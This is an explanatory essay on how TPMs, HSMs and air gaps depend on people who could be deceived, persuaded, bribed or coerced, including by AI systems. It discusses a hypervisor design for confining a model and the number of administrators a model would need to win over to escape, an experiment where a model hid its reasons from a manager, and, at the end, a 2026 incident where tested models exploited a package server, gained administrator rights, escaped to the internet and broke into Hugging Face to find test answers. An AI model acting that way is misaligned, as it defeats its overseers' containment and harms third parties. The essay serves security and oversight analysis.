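# Physical trust anchors against AI systems that can persuade people with access

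## What is a physical trust anchor, and which people does it depend on?

A physical trust anchor is a device or physical arrangement that is assumed to work correctly and on which the rest of a system's security depends. For example, a company may sign its software updates so that customers' machines install only what it released. It keeps the signing key in a sealed box in a locked room, and two employees hold the cards that switch the box on. An intruder who controlled every other computer in the company still could not copy the key. The two employees cannot copy it either, but they can enable its use. The anchor also depends on the people who chose, delivered and installed the box, and on whoever repairs it. Security chips, key stores and isolated networks all depend on people in similar roles, and an AI system that can hold a convincing conversation can try to persuade them, which older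 malicious software could not do.

In cryptography, a trust anchor is the point at which checking stops. A computer checks a signature with one key, checks that key with another, and eventually reaches a key that nothing else verifies. The *trust anchor* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines the anchor as an entity "for which trust is assumed", and also as a key that people trust because a manufacturer built it directly into hardware or software. A physical trust anchor extends the idea from keys to physical things, such as a chip, a box, a room or the absence of a cable.

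A trusted platform module (TPM) is a chip that records what software a computer started with and releases secrets only if that record matches the expected one. NIST's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM)* entry describes it as guarding "small amounts of sensitive information", which often include the key that decrypts the computer's disk. Some security chips can also sign a statement about which software and firmware a machine is running. This process, called attestation, lets a remote computer decide whether to deal with the machine. The sealed box in the example is a hardware security module (HSM), a device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them on request without revealing them. NIST's *Hardware Security Module (HSM)* entry calls the protection "tamper-evident and intrusion-resistant", meaning that the case is hard to force open and forcing it leaves marks.

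An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a protected system and the outside. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) adds that data may still cross, but "only manually, under human control", as when a person carries a disk across a room from one computer to another. The definition therefore includes both a route for data and a person who controls it.

### The adversary without hands

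Designers of such hardware normally consider two separate kinds of attacker. The first works through software. It can run code on any machine it has taken over and send any message that the network carries, but it cannot touch the device. The second is a thief or dishonest employee with physical access, and locks, seals and tamper-resistant cases protect against that person. TPMs and HSMs are known mainly for resisting software attacks. Even if an attacker controls the whole operating system, the key stays inside the device, because the device has no command that outputs it in readable form.

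*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) applies the familiar idea of a software attacker to AI. It proposes special processors and a hypervisor (the layer of software that controls what a guest program can reach) to confine a model that might be dangerous. The attacker is the deployed model itself, which receives inputs, computes on them and produces outputs. The hypervisor can watch and close every channel that carries these inputs and outputs, and the model's processors have no wiring to the hypervisor's memory.

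Mickens and colleagues count the hypervisor, the silicon and the physical kill switches as trusted, but the administrators as only "partially trusted". They expect the model to attempt social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring people into giving access or information. In case a technician is manipulated, the chips must reveal any tampering, and inspectors must check that the old hardware is intact and that nobody has added any. To guard against manipulated administrators, the design requires five of seven votes, cast through a hardware security module (HSM), to relax the model's confinement, but only three to tighten it.

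A model that had won over four of the seven administrators still could not get its confinement relaxed, and the other three could still vote to shut it down. If it won over a fifth administrator, it could get out, and the two who remained loyal would be too few to vote for tightening its confinement. Mickens and colleagues do not test whether a model could win over five people. Their paper proposes a design, and they concede that any discussion of confining such systems was speculative when they wrote it.

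Still, the proposal addresses the right problem, which philosophers and AI researchers have long discussed as the "AI box". An AI system that can talk to staff combines the two attackers that hardware designers had treated separately. It can't handle the hardware itself, but it can message someone who can. If both employees of the signing company present their cards for an update that should never go out, the HSM signs it, even though the device is working correctly. The signature is the same whether the employees are well informed, deceived or bribed.

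### The people around one key

IANA, the body that coordinates the internet's names and numbers, publishes an unusually full account of the people a single key depends on. The key lets computers check that the topmost records of the domain name system, the internet's directory of names, are genuine. IANA keeps it in HSMs at two sites. Its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) sets a minimum number of people for each role, and the minimums add up to 35.

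| Role | Fewest people | What the person holds or does |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | 2 | Runs each ceremony from a script; holds the second key that every deposit box needs |
| Internal witness | 2 | Watches, and attests that the ceremony followed the script |
| Controller of the equipment safe | 4 | Knows the combination of the safe that contains the HSM |
| Controller of the credentials safe | 4 | Knows the combination of the safe that contains the deposit boxes |
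| Crypto officer | 14 | Holds the key to one deposit box, with the credentials for activating the HSM inside |
| Recovery key share holder | 7 | Keeps one of seven shares of the key that protects the backups |
| System administrator | 2 | Holds the codes for the door and alarm systems; fixes equipment |

A routine signing needs at least nine people. Three of them are crypto officers, who must come from separate organisations with no affiliation to the operator under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025). The same policy prints the single PIN shared by all the officers' smartcards. Since the PIN is not secret, the key's protection depends on where the cards are and who has to be in the room. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* lists a second administrator and a second witness, who stay in the ceremony room while the first pair goes into the safe room, so that nobody is ever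 alone in either room.

The count of thirty-five leaves out everyone who made, sold or shipped the HSM. Of all these people, the designer has the most influence, because the designer decides what functions the chip has, and software can use only the functions built into the finished chip. A weakness in the design also goes into every unit sold. IANA checks the designer's work indirectly, by accepting only HSMs that have passed, or are undergoing, validation against a US federal standard for cryptographic devices.

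The firmware signer has almost as much reach as the designer. Firmware is the program stored inside the device, and a device that takes updates will run any firmware with the maker's valid signature. Whoever approves that signature can therefore change devices already installed in other countries. Malicious code on a neighbouring server can do that only by exploiting a flaw in the device.

The buyer chooses the maker and the seller, and can bring in a new machine through an ordinary purchase. The courier then has the device, or its keys, outside the locked room. IANA advises couriers carrying key material not to travel as a group, has all of them initial each package, and treats a new key as compromised if the chain of custody breaks on the way. The installer has to check that the device delivered is the one the organisation ordered. At IANA, this means comparing an HSM's serial number, and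 the number on its sealed bag, with details the manufacturer supplied by a separate route. A program on the device could not make this check, because a substituted device would run its own programs.

Once the anchor is in service, a key holder supplies the card or the presence that the device needs to operate, and an approver decides what the device may be used for. One person often does both, but the jobs are different, because a key holder can guard a card perfectly without knowing what the signature will release. Approvers also make decisions that the script doesn't cover. When something unplanned happens in an IANA ceremony, such as a hardware fault or a safe that will not open, the ceremony administrator alone decides what to do after consulting the witness.

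A repairer has a legitimate reason to open equipment. A broken seal shows that somebody opened a case, but not why, so IANA allows maintenance on the contents of the equipment safe only when an administrator, a witness and a safe controller are present. A guard decides who else can come near the equipment. IANA's system administrators come closest to this role because they hold the alarm codes and may escort outsiders such as maintenance workers, though they too need a witness with them to enter the ceremony room.

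### Deceiving, persuading, bribing and coercing

An attacker can influence any of these people through deception, persuasion, bribery or coercion. Deception gives a person a false belief, so they do what would be right if that belief were true. Persuasion changes what a person wants or thinks is right, and it may require only true statements. Bribery offers money or something else the person values in exchange for the act, while coercion uses a threat. Real cases often combine these methods, as when a recruiter offers a bribe and lies about who is paying.

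*How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) classifies insider cases on several scales, two of which are relevant here. (Martin is a former head of the UK's centre for protecting national infrastructure, and Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute.) Intentionality is how far the person knew that the act was illicit and potentially harmful. External influence ranges from people who direct themselves to people whom an outsider manipulates, directs or coerces. A deceived technician and a bribed one are both under heavy external influence, but the deceived one intends no harm, while the bribed one knows the act is illicit.

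Whether someone with access is deceived, persuaded, bribed or coerced determines what can catch the act in time. A deceived person will often describe the request openly to a colleague, and a call to the supposed sender may expose the lie. That call won't stop someone who has come to agree with the attacker. A bribed employee has strong reason to keep quiet, though the payment may leave a trail, and a coerced one may be hoping that somebody notices. An AI system also needs different things for each method. Deception and persuasion take only words, while bribery takes money and a way to pay it, and coercion takes a hold over the person or a convincing pretence of one.

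All of this makes "insider" hard to define. Martin and Mercer define a human insider as a person who betrays an organisation's trust through conduct that could do harm. Their wording doesn't fit the deceived technician well, since the technician has betrayed nobody, but their intentionality scale does include unwitting insiders. Shirey's definition suits hardware better. It defines an insider as someone who is authorised to use a system and uses it in a way that whoever granted the authorisation did not approve, which covers both spies and people who have been deceived.

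### An AI as insider, and an AI that recruits one

Shirey's definition uses "entity" rather than "person". Martin and Mercer deliberately make the same substitution in their own definition, which then covers an AI system to which an organisation has given access to its data and machines. Unlike an outside attacker, such an AI insider has trust and legitimate access. Martin and Mercer suggest that it might also gain more access by persuading a manager that it cannot do its tasks otherwise, much as human employees accumulate permissions over the years.

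When an AI recruits a human insider, it takes the role that a foreign intelligence service or criminal gang would ordinarily have. Martin and Mercer consider insiders recruited and directed by a capable outsider to have the greatest potential for harm. One AI system can be both insider and recruiter, and to attack a physical trust anchor it would probably have to be both, because an AI insider may well have permission to send requests to an HSM but cannot insert a card, open the case or carry a disk across an air gap. Martin and Mercer treat this lack of a body as a significant difference between human and AI insiders, but they expect the difference to shrink quickly as robots and drones improve.

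What an attacker can do also depends on whether a person is directing the AI. A system acting on its own is limited to the channels, accounts and money it can reach from its deployment, and its operators may be reading the logs. A human attacker can handle objects, pay cash and turn up in person, and can use the AI to produce research and fluent messages in any quantity. Martin and Mercer describe one such arrangement, in which outsiders subvert an organisation's AI system, which then advises them on how to deceive the staff.

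Evidence about directed attacks only partly applies to undirected ones. Criminals' success with AI-written messages shows that staff can fall for them, but not whether a model would ever send them unprompted. Laboratory tests can show how a model behaves unprompted, but not whether it would fool staff at work. In one experiment that Martin and Mercer recount, a language model acting as a trader used an illicit tip and then hid its reasons from its manager. They caution that one can explain such behaviour without supposing that the model intended to deceive in the human sense. Whatever the explanation, misleading a manager in a test falls far short of persuading a wary technician to open a safe.

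## What do TPMs and HSMs guarantee?

A TPM makes it very hard for software to falsify the record of how a computer started, and an HSM makes it very hard for anyone to copy a key stored in it. Neither device can detect whether somebody has deceived the people who set its rules or send it requests.

### How a TPM records what a computer started with

When a computer starts, a small piece of firmware loads the rest of the firmware, which loads the boot loader, which loads the operating system. In a measured boot, each program computes a measurement of the next one and sends it to the TPM before handing over control. The measurement comes from a hash function, H, which turns data of any length into a number of fixed length. Changing one character of a file gives a completely different number. With a modern hash function, nobody has a practical way to make a second file that gives the same number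 as the first.

The TPM keeps these measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs). A typical TPM has 24, according to TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, the documentation of an open-source project for PC firmware. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only "extend" the register, which means that the TPM joins the new measurement to the old value and hashes the two together:

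PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

The two bars mean that one number directly follows the other. After several extensions, the register holds a single number that depends on every measurement and their order. *Platform Configuration Registers*, a chapter of Arthur and Challener's handbook on TPMs, explains that the hash cannot be reversed, so nobody can remove a measurement.

As a toy example, suppose H writes the old value followed by the new measurement as one four-digit number, divides it by 97, and keeps the remainder. The register starts at 00, and the firmware, boot loader and operating system have the measurements 12, 34 and 56. Then someone changes only the boot loader, and its measurement becomes 35.

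| Stage | Original files | Changed boot loader |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 00 | 00 |
| Firmware | 0012 → 12 | 0012 → 12 |
| Boot loader | 1234 → 70 | 1235 → 71 |
| Operating system | 7056 → 72 | 7156 → 75 |

The operating system is the same in both columns, but the register's final values differ because each value depends on the one before.

Suppose the administrator had earlier sealed the disk encryption key to the value 72. OpenXT's *TPM PCRS Values* defines sealing as encrypting a secret and fixing the state that the TPM must be in to decrypt it. With the original files, the register reaches 72 and the TPM releases the key. With the changed boot loader, the register reaches 75, so the TPM does not release the key and the disk stays unreadable.

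With the toy function, the changed boot loader could repair the record, because one extra measurement of 41 would take the register from 75 back to 72. With a real hash function, finding such a measurement would take more computation than anyone could carry out. The boot loader also can't hide its own measurement, because the firmware sent that to the TPM before the boot loader ran. But no earlier program can measure the first one that runs, so at that point the whole record depends on the manufacturer.

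Attestation uses the same registers to show another computer what the machine loaded at startup. The TPM signs the current values with a key that stays in the chip, and the other computer checks the signature. It then compares the values with a policy that states the expected measurements, as Intel's documentation for its own checking service describes. A company's server could refuse to send confidential files to the machine that reported 75. The TPM records the change to the boot loader, withholds the secrets sealed to the old value, and allows other computers to detect the change, but it does not stop the changed boot loader from running.

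A single number can't show which file changed, so the firmware also logs each measurement. Anyone can run the logged measurements through the formula to check that they produce the register's value. Under TianoCore's rules, the registers must exclude anything that varies from one start to the next, such as the clock, and anything that identifies an individual machine, such as a serial number. Two computers with the same software and settings should therefore produce the same values, so an administrator can work out the right values in advance.

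### Who decides which measurements count as good

In the toy example, 72 is the good value only because the administrator chose it. If the administrator had chosen 75, the TPM would have sealed the disk key to 75 instead.

The UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry*, a reference for developers of Linux systems, describes two ways to seal a secret. One is to seal it to an exact register value, but then somebody has to seal it again whenever an update changes the measured software. The other is to seal it to any value signed with a particular key. This makes updates much easier, because the key holder can approve new software for thousands of machines without visiting any of them, but it also makes the key holder a much more attractive target. If an attacker persuaded the key holder to approve a malicious boot loader, every machine that accepts the key would release its secrets to that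 boot loader, even though every register was accurate and every TPM was working correctly.

Attestation similarly depends on whoever writes the reference values that a machine must match to pass. In TianoCore's *Understanding the Trusted Boot Chain Implementation* (2021), the checking computer compares the machine's registers and log with a manifest of these values. The manufacturer also has influence through secure boot, a separate mechanism that lets a computer run only software signed with approved keys. PCR 7 records the approved keys, so it would reveal that somebody had added one, but a person would still have to decide whether the addition was legitimate.

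Measurements often change for legitimate reasons. Dasharo, a firmware maker, publishes a guide to its measurements so that users can choose which registers to seal secrets to and know when to expect new values. Some measurements depend on what the user does while the computer starts. An administrator who sees an unexpected value will therefore often have an innocent explanation for it, which makes it easier for an attacker to persuade them to accept it.

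The registers also record little about what happens after startup. An approved operating system may contain a flaw that an attacker exploits an hour later, or it may carry out a harmful command from a deceived administrator, and neither event changes the measurement taken at startup.

### How an HSM uses a key without revealing it

An HSM normally generates the key itself, so no readable copy exists outside it. A program that needs a signature sends the HSM a request containing the data to sign and naming the key and the operation. The HSM checks who is asking and whether its policy allows the request. If the request passes, the HSM computes the signature internally and returns only the result. To make a backup, the HSM encrypts the key before exporting it, so the backup is only as safe as the arrangements for decrypting it.

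A policy can specify which accounts may use a key, which operations they may perform with it, and how many people must approve. It can't easily restrict the purpose of a request. When an HSM signs a software update, it usually receives only the update's hash, and the hash of a malicious update looks as random as the hash of a good one. The HSM will sign any request that satisfies the policy, regardless of who came up with it.

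Protection against theft is still valuable. A thief with a copy of the key can sign anything, anywhere, without leaving a record, until everyone who relies on the key stops accepting it. An attacker who can only send requests to the HSM can no longer sign once somebody cuts off access, and the HSM's log may show what it signed. But a log doesn't undo a signature, and an attacker who wants only one malicious update or one large payment can do as much damage with a single accepted request as with a stolen key.

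FIPS 140, the US federal standard for such devices, focuses on keeping intruders out of them. The current version is FIPS 140-3. *What Is FIPS 140-3?*, a guide by the HSM maker Entrust, lists validations under the previous version as historical since 21 September 2026. The standard has four levels, which the table describes based on summaries by the testing laboratory atsec (2019, 2024) and the consultancy Corsec (*FIPS 140-3*).

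| Level | What it adds physically | How operators must identify themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts | No requirement |
| 2 | An opaque cover, and visible evidence of tampering | By role or as individuals |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating; detection of, and response to, the opening of covers and doors; individually numbered seals; protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages, or tests of how the device behaves under them | As individuals |
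| 4 | Detection of tampering from any direction; built-in protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages; protection against deliberately induced faults | As individuals, with more than one kind of proof |

A device that detects tampering usually erases its keys, so an intruder who gets through the case finds none to copy. Numbered seals stop someone from replacing a broken seal unnoticed with a new one of the same type, but only if a person recorded the original number and compares it later.

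The right-hand column lists the requirements for the people who operate the device, which establish who is making a request. At level 4, an operator might need both a card and a fingerprint, but an employee who believes a false story has both. FIPS 140-3 also requires some devices to log the use of an administrator's security functions, as atsec notes, which may help investigators afterwards. A level 4 certificate is good evidence that a thief will not get the key out of the box, but it provides almost no information about how easily someone could talk the operators into using the key.

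### The Bybit theft of February 2025

The theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai, is the clearest large case of people approving something that their screens did not show. Bybit kept much of its ether, a digital currency, in a "cold wallet", whose keys stayed offline. The people who could move the money kept their keys on hardware wallets. A hardware wallet is a pocket-sized device similar to an HSM. It stores a key, displays a request and signs it when the owner confirms. At least three of these people had to sign each transfer. They prepared and reviewed transfers in Safe{Wallet}, another company's web application.

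The attack began at that other company. A week after the theft, the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) reported that a forensic review had concluded that the attackers compromised a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer. From there they altered the web application. The altered version worked normally for everyone except Bybit's signers, according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, which Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) wrote for the security firm NCC Group.

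On 21 February, Bybit made a scheduled transfer from the cold wallet to a "hot" one, which is connected to the internet and pays out customers' withdrawals. Its chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed from his home in Singapore after two other executives. According to CertiK, a blockchain security company, Zhou explained that evening that the web application had shown the correct address and transaction details, but the hardware wallet had received different data. He said he had not checked the details on the device's own screen before signing. The approval gave the attackers control of the cold wallet.

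In its first statement, Bybit (2025) said it detected the activity at about 12:30 UTC and lost over 400,000 ether and related tokens, worth more than $1.5 billion. Zhou learned of the theft from the chief financial officer half an hour after signing, according to *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a New York Times article syndicated in the Oman Observer. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to a North Korean operation it calls TraderTraitor.

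None of the published findings attributes the attack to the hardware wallets, which kept the keys secret and signed what their owners told them to sign. The forensic review found no flaw in the program that controlled the wallet on the blockchain either. In a second statement, Bybit (2025) reported that two outside forensic firms had found no compromise of the exchange's own systems. Before those findings were published, Blockworks' *Bybit attack shows ‘fundamental’ need for institutional-grade security* reported that the technology chief of Ledger, which makes hardware wallets, suspected the attackers had also got into several of Bybit's machines, but called this speculation.

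Checking a request on a signing device is useful only if the signer can understand what the device displays. In Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, an investigator at the analysis company Chainalysis said that the signers approved the request without verifying the full details on their devices, which puts much of the responsibility for the theft on them. Rivas and colleagues are more forgiving, though they agree that a close look at the type of operation could have prevented the theft. They point out that the genuine and false requests looked much alike, that people could not readily read the data in either, and that Bybit had intentionally approved an operation of the same type in January.

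Requiring three signatures helped little because the signers all relied on the same altered application. Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, concluded that such wallets are not secure if an attacker can deceive the signers.

The thieves deceived the signers without arguing with them or having any relationship with them. An attacker who controls the software around a signing device, whether human or AI, also controls much of what the approver sees. Persuasive skill may have mattered earlier in the attack. According to a report by the wallet company Dfns, cited in *Communications of the ACM*, the attackers got into the developer's machine through social engineering, though Rivas and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that the details were still unknown.

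### When somebody can reach the chip

Bybit's attackers never touched a device, but a person with physical access to a machine can threaten some widely used security chips more directly.

Cloud companies rent out processors with a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or secure enclave, that is supposed to keep a customer's data hidden even from the company that runs the machine. Using enclaves this way is called confidential computing. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the idea as separating who runs the chip, who secures it, and who controls the data. Because the chip can attest that it ran the right code, the customer doesn't have to trust the cloud company's staff.

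In 2025, researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that defeat this protection on some Intel and AMD processors if the attacker has physical access to the server. The first two worked on an older generation of hardware, while TEE.fail worked on the newest products. The TEE.fail researchers told SecurityWeek that their attack also breaks attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors, which run many AI models, because that attestation depends on the processors they had defeated. A post on an Ethereum research forum, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, reports that they forged an attestation with nonsensical measurements that still passed at Intel's highest level of trust. A remote customer would have no reason to doubt such an attestation.

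Intel and AMD replied that they did not design their products to resist physical attacks of this type. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's position that such attacks are "out of scope". The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD gave the same reason for not planning a fix. The forum post adds that a software update could not repair the memory encryption in Intel's chips.

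The vendors' position is consistent, and every security product has to exclude some attackers. But it weakens the promise that customers need not trust the cloud company's staff. If the chip does not protect against someone with physical access to the server, locks, cameras and the loyalty of technicians have to. The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. An attacker working through a technician would need the technician to do skilled work on the machine, not just to be careless for a moment. For an AI system that cannot touch the hardware itself, this looks much harder than getting an executive to approve a routine transfer. Physical attacks also matter much less for a level 3 or level 4 HSM, which has an enclosure designed to protect against them.

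### Does automation remove the people?

One response to the Bybit theft is to let software decide what the keys may sign, so that the decision doesn't rest with a tired executive who can be deceived. Rivas and colleagues suggest that an internal service checking each transaction against fixed rules might have prevented the theft. A rule allowing the cold wallet only to send ether to Bybit's own hot wallet would have given the same result whatever Zhou's screen displayed. But the protection depends largely on what the software checks. Bybit already had an AI system looking for suspicious withdrawals, and a Check Point researcher told *Communications of the ACM* that such systems struggle when attackers deceive the approvers, because the resulting transactions can look normal.

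Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, had gone further with its hot wallets. Exchanges let these wallets pay out without a person approving each withdrawal (Donnelly, 2026, *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*). On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance's hot wallets. Binance found no evidence that its keys had leaked (Heffernan, 2026, *Binance*). Its own systems had produced valid signatures for the thieves' transactions.

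The thieves had spent five months targeting the people who maintained those systems. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the exchange's incident report. In June an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a developer tool the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers had learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews with a fake company, including a video call with its supposed chief executive, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware. The attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service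 that signs payments. By 3 November, exchanges and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen money.

At Bybit, the attackers deceived three people into approving the transaction that enabled the theft. At Binance, an automated system had replaced human approvers, so the attackers deceived engineers who had access to that system.

TPMs and HSMs also depend on people. Even if a manufacturer automates firmware signing, somebody has to maintain the signing system. The Safe{Wallet} developer was in a comparable position, since changes made from one compromised machine reached the customer's screens without the customer's agreement.

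People still have to write the policies that replace daily approvals. An organisation can examine a policy slowly and have several people question it, which is an advantage because someone approving routine transfers soon stops reading them closely. But one bad change to the policy applies to every later request, so an attacker who would have had to deceive an approver each time might need to deceive the policy's author only once.

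Recovery is the hardest job to automate. A TPM that has sealed a disk key will not release it after a failed repair or an unexpected firmware update, even to the rightful owner. Organisations therefore commonly keep a recovery key somewhere else, and the person who hands it out can open the disk whatever the registers contain. In the toy example, anyone who persuaded the help desk to read out that key could unlock the files on the machine whose register ended at 75. HSM backups raise the same problem, which is why IANA divides the key that protects its backups among seven people.

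An owner could avoid giving anyone the power to change the firmware or recover the keys by choosing a device that accepts no new firmware and keeping no recovery key. Nobody could then talk an employee into misusing those powers. But a flaw in the firmware would remain for the life of the device, and if the chip broke, everything that depended on its keys would be lost. An organisation that can't accept those risks has to give someone the power to change the firmware or recover the keys.

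## How well have air gaps held?

In nearly every publicly known breach of an air gap, malicious software crossed on a USB drive, and the person who plugged it in usually seems not to have known what was on it. Unlike a TPM, an air gap doesn't check anything. It lasts only as long as the people using the machines inside keep the network disconnected.

The missing connection is a serious obstacle for an attacker on the internet, who cannot probe the isolated machines for weaknesses or log in with a stolen password. If malware gets in some other way, the attacker can't easily send it new instructions, and anything it copies stays inside until somebody carries it out. According to the security company ESET, breaking into an air-gapped network takes far more resources than breaking into a connected one. ESET reported in 2024 that only "APT" groups, well-resourced hacking teams that often work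 for a state, had built sets of tools for the job.

### What has to cross the gap

An isolated machine's software still has flaws, so somebody has to bring in updates. Alexis Dorais-Joncas, then a researcher at ESET, said in the company's announcement of a survey of attacks on air-gapped systems that an air gap does not stop attackers from exploiting outdated systems or "poor employee habits". Data also has to come in, and finished work has to go out. When a part fails, a technician may arrive with a laptop to diagnose the fault and leave with the broken part.

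Removable media such as USB drives are the usual way to move data across an air gap. They are cheap and work in both directions, but this means a drive that brings in an update can also take documents out. Staff can also carry information across without a device by reading it on one side and typing it in on the other.

Some organisations replace drives with a one-way link, or data diode. A typical one has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a detector at the other, so no signal can travel back. A power station can send its readings to head office over an outward link, and an intruder there cannot send commands back over it to the turbines. Updates have to travel inward, though, and an inward link carries malicious updates as easily as genuine ones, so somebody still has to inspect each file or decide to trust its supplier.

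### Agent.btz and Stuxnet

*Mind The Gap* (2024), a paper on air gaps, includes agent.btz in its list of past breaches. Agent.btz was a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and it infected a classified US military network. William Lynn, then the deputy secretary of defence, gave the official account in *Foreign Affairs* magazine in 2010. In 2008, somebody put a flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. A foreign intelligence agency had placed the worm on the drive, and it spread through classified and unclassified systems before anyone noticed.

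The Washington Post reported in 2011 that National Security Agency analysts found the worm because it was trying to send signals out of the classified network. Former officials believed that the carrier had earlier used the drive on an infected public computer. If they were right, the carrier was careless but didn't know about the worm. The military banned USB drives in November 2008 and partly lifted the ban in 2010, presumably because people still needed to move files for work.

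Stuxnet was a worm built to damage the uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, where the control computers had no internet connection. It changed the centrifuges' speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings, much as Bybit's signers saw a normal transfer. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither has officially acknowledged it.

Researchers at the security company Symantec traced the infections they studied to five organisations in Iran. The attackers apparently expected contractors to carry the worm into the plant on a drive or laptop, and there is no public evidence that the contractors knew they were carrying it.

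The attackers may have had a recruit's help with an earlier version of the worm. In 2019 Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported for Yahoo News that the Dutch intelligence service had recruited an engineer at the request of the CIA and Israel's Mossad. By their account, he got into Natanz in 2007 through a front company, collected information about its systems and helped get the worm inside, and the attackers turned to the contractors once they no longer had him.

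In 2024 Modderkolk added in the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that the engineer was a Dutchman who had since died, and that the worm may have come in with water pumps he installed. Ralph Langner, who had analysed Stuxnet in detail, rejected the idea that a pump could carry it. According to the reports, the engineer knew he was working for an intelligence service, but it is unclear whether he knew what he was delivering. The reports rely heavily on unnamed intelligence sources, so the details remain uncertain.

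In June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, found Stuxnet outside the Natanz plant, on a customer's computer in Iran that kept restarting. By then the worm had spread to many machines that had nothing to do with the plant. If the press accounts are right, the attackers first reached the plant through a recruit and later through people who did not know they were helping. A defence that only looked for disloyal staff would have missed the second group.

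### ESET's survey and the GoldenJackal cases

In 2021 Dorais-Joncas and his colleague Facundo Muñoz published a survey of malware built for air-gapped networks. They found 17 sets of tools from the previous 15 years, and according to SecurityWeek four of them emerged in 2020. All 17 attacked only Windows computers. Vumetric's *Researches Detail 17 Malicious Frameworks Used to Attack Air-Gapped Networks* (2021) quotes the two researchers as saying that all were for espionage and used USB drives to move data in and out.

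*Jumping the air gap* (Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz, 2022) is good evidence about how attackers cross air gaps but poor evidence about how often they succeed. Neither an air gap that keeps everyone out nor a breach that nobody detects gives researchers any malware to study. Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz also count only malware that sets up a hidden, offline means of communication between the attacker and the isolated system, so they would leave out a program that somebody carried in once and that did its damage without reporting back.

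They also divide the tools into "connected" and "offline" types. With a connected type, the attacker controls a computer on the internet, and a drive travels between that computer and the isolated one. An offline type has no such computer, so it would seem to need someone on site to bring the drive in and collect it, and that person would probably know why they were doing it.

ESET's 2024 report on the spying group GoldenJackal describes the connected type in use. The group targeted a South Asian embassy in Belarus, where ESET detected its tools in August and September 2019 and again in July 2021. It also repeatedly attacked a government organisation in a European Union country between May 2022 and March 2024. ESET could not establish which state, if any, the group works for.

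At the embassy, stolen files and new malicious programs crossed the air gap on USB drives that staff used for work. ESET did not identify who carried the drives or recover every component, so part of its account is inferred. It believes the malware disguised itself on the drive so that a user would open it on the isolated computer, as a related tool from the same group does. That would have been the only time the attackers had to deceive anyone. Afterwards, the malware ran by itself on the isolated computer, and the attackers needed staff only to keep moving the drive back and forth.

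ESET still doesn't know how the group first got into the connected computers. It found the tools used in the European case in May 2022, but at first could not tell whose they were. Later the attackers used a tool resembling one that the security company Kaspersky had publicly linked to GoldenJackal. That let ESET connect the cases and work backwards to the 2019 embassy attack.

Apart from the engineer at Natanz, nobody in these cases is reported to have dealt with the attackers. The carriers' ordinary habits were enough to get the attacks across the air gap. An AI system's ability to persuade would therefore matter most at sites that already guard against those habits, for example by banning drives or inspecting every file, because an attacker there would need somebody to make an exception.

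Laboratory researchers have also shown that data can leave an isolated computer as radio waves, sound or other physical signals. *Mind The Gap* describes how attackers first breach the network by some other means, such as a tampered product or an insider, and their malware then collects the data to be sent. They also need a receiver within range. None of the 17 sets of tools in ESET's survey relied on such a channel in place of a USB drive, which suggests that real attackers seldom use them. A related technique needs no malware on the protected machine. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, of the research organisation RAND, explains that malware on a phone lying on a desk can work out a password from the sound of somebody typing it. This still requires a person to bring the phone into the room.

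### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The environment had no direct internet access, but it was not air-gapped. OpenAI (2026) explained that the models could install software packages through an internal server, which fetched the packages from public collections and kept copies.

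The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. In its later technical report, OpenAI said that some work in the research environment needed software packages, and that using an internal server reduced direct contact with the outside and made installation more reliable. The server had to connect to both the internet and the models. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the server and used it to get out.

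The first signs had come two months earlier, in May, when agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks with software tools) began leaving notes for one another on the package server during training. By 26 May some had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this activity around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

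On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the server and made it unavailable. Staff then discovered that agents had gained administrator rights on it. Staff rebuilt the server, blocked the routes they had found, and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

The models were looking for the test's answers, which they inferred Hugging Face might hold. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its production systems. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing that the attackers were models under test. OpenAI linked the intrusion to the test on 20 July, after a separate alert the day before.

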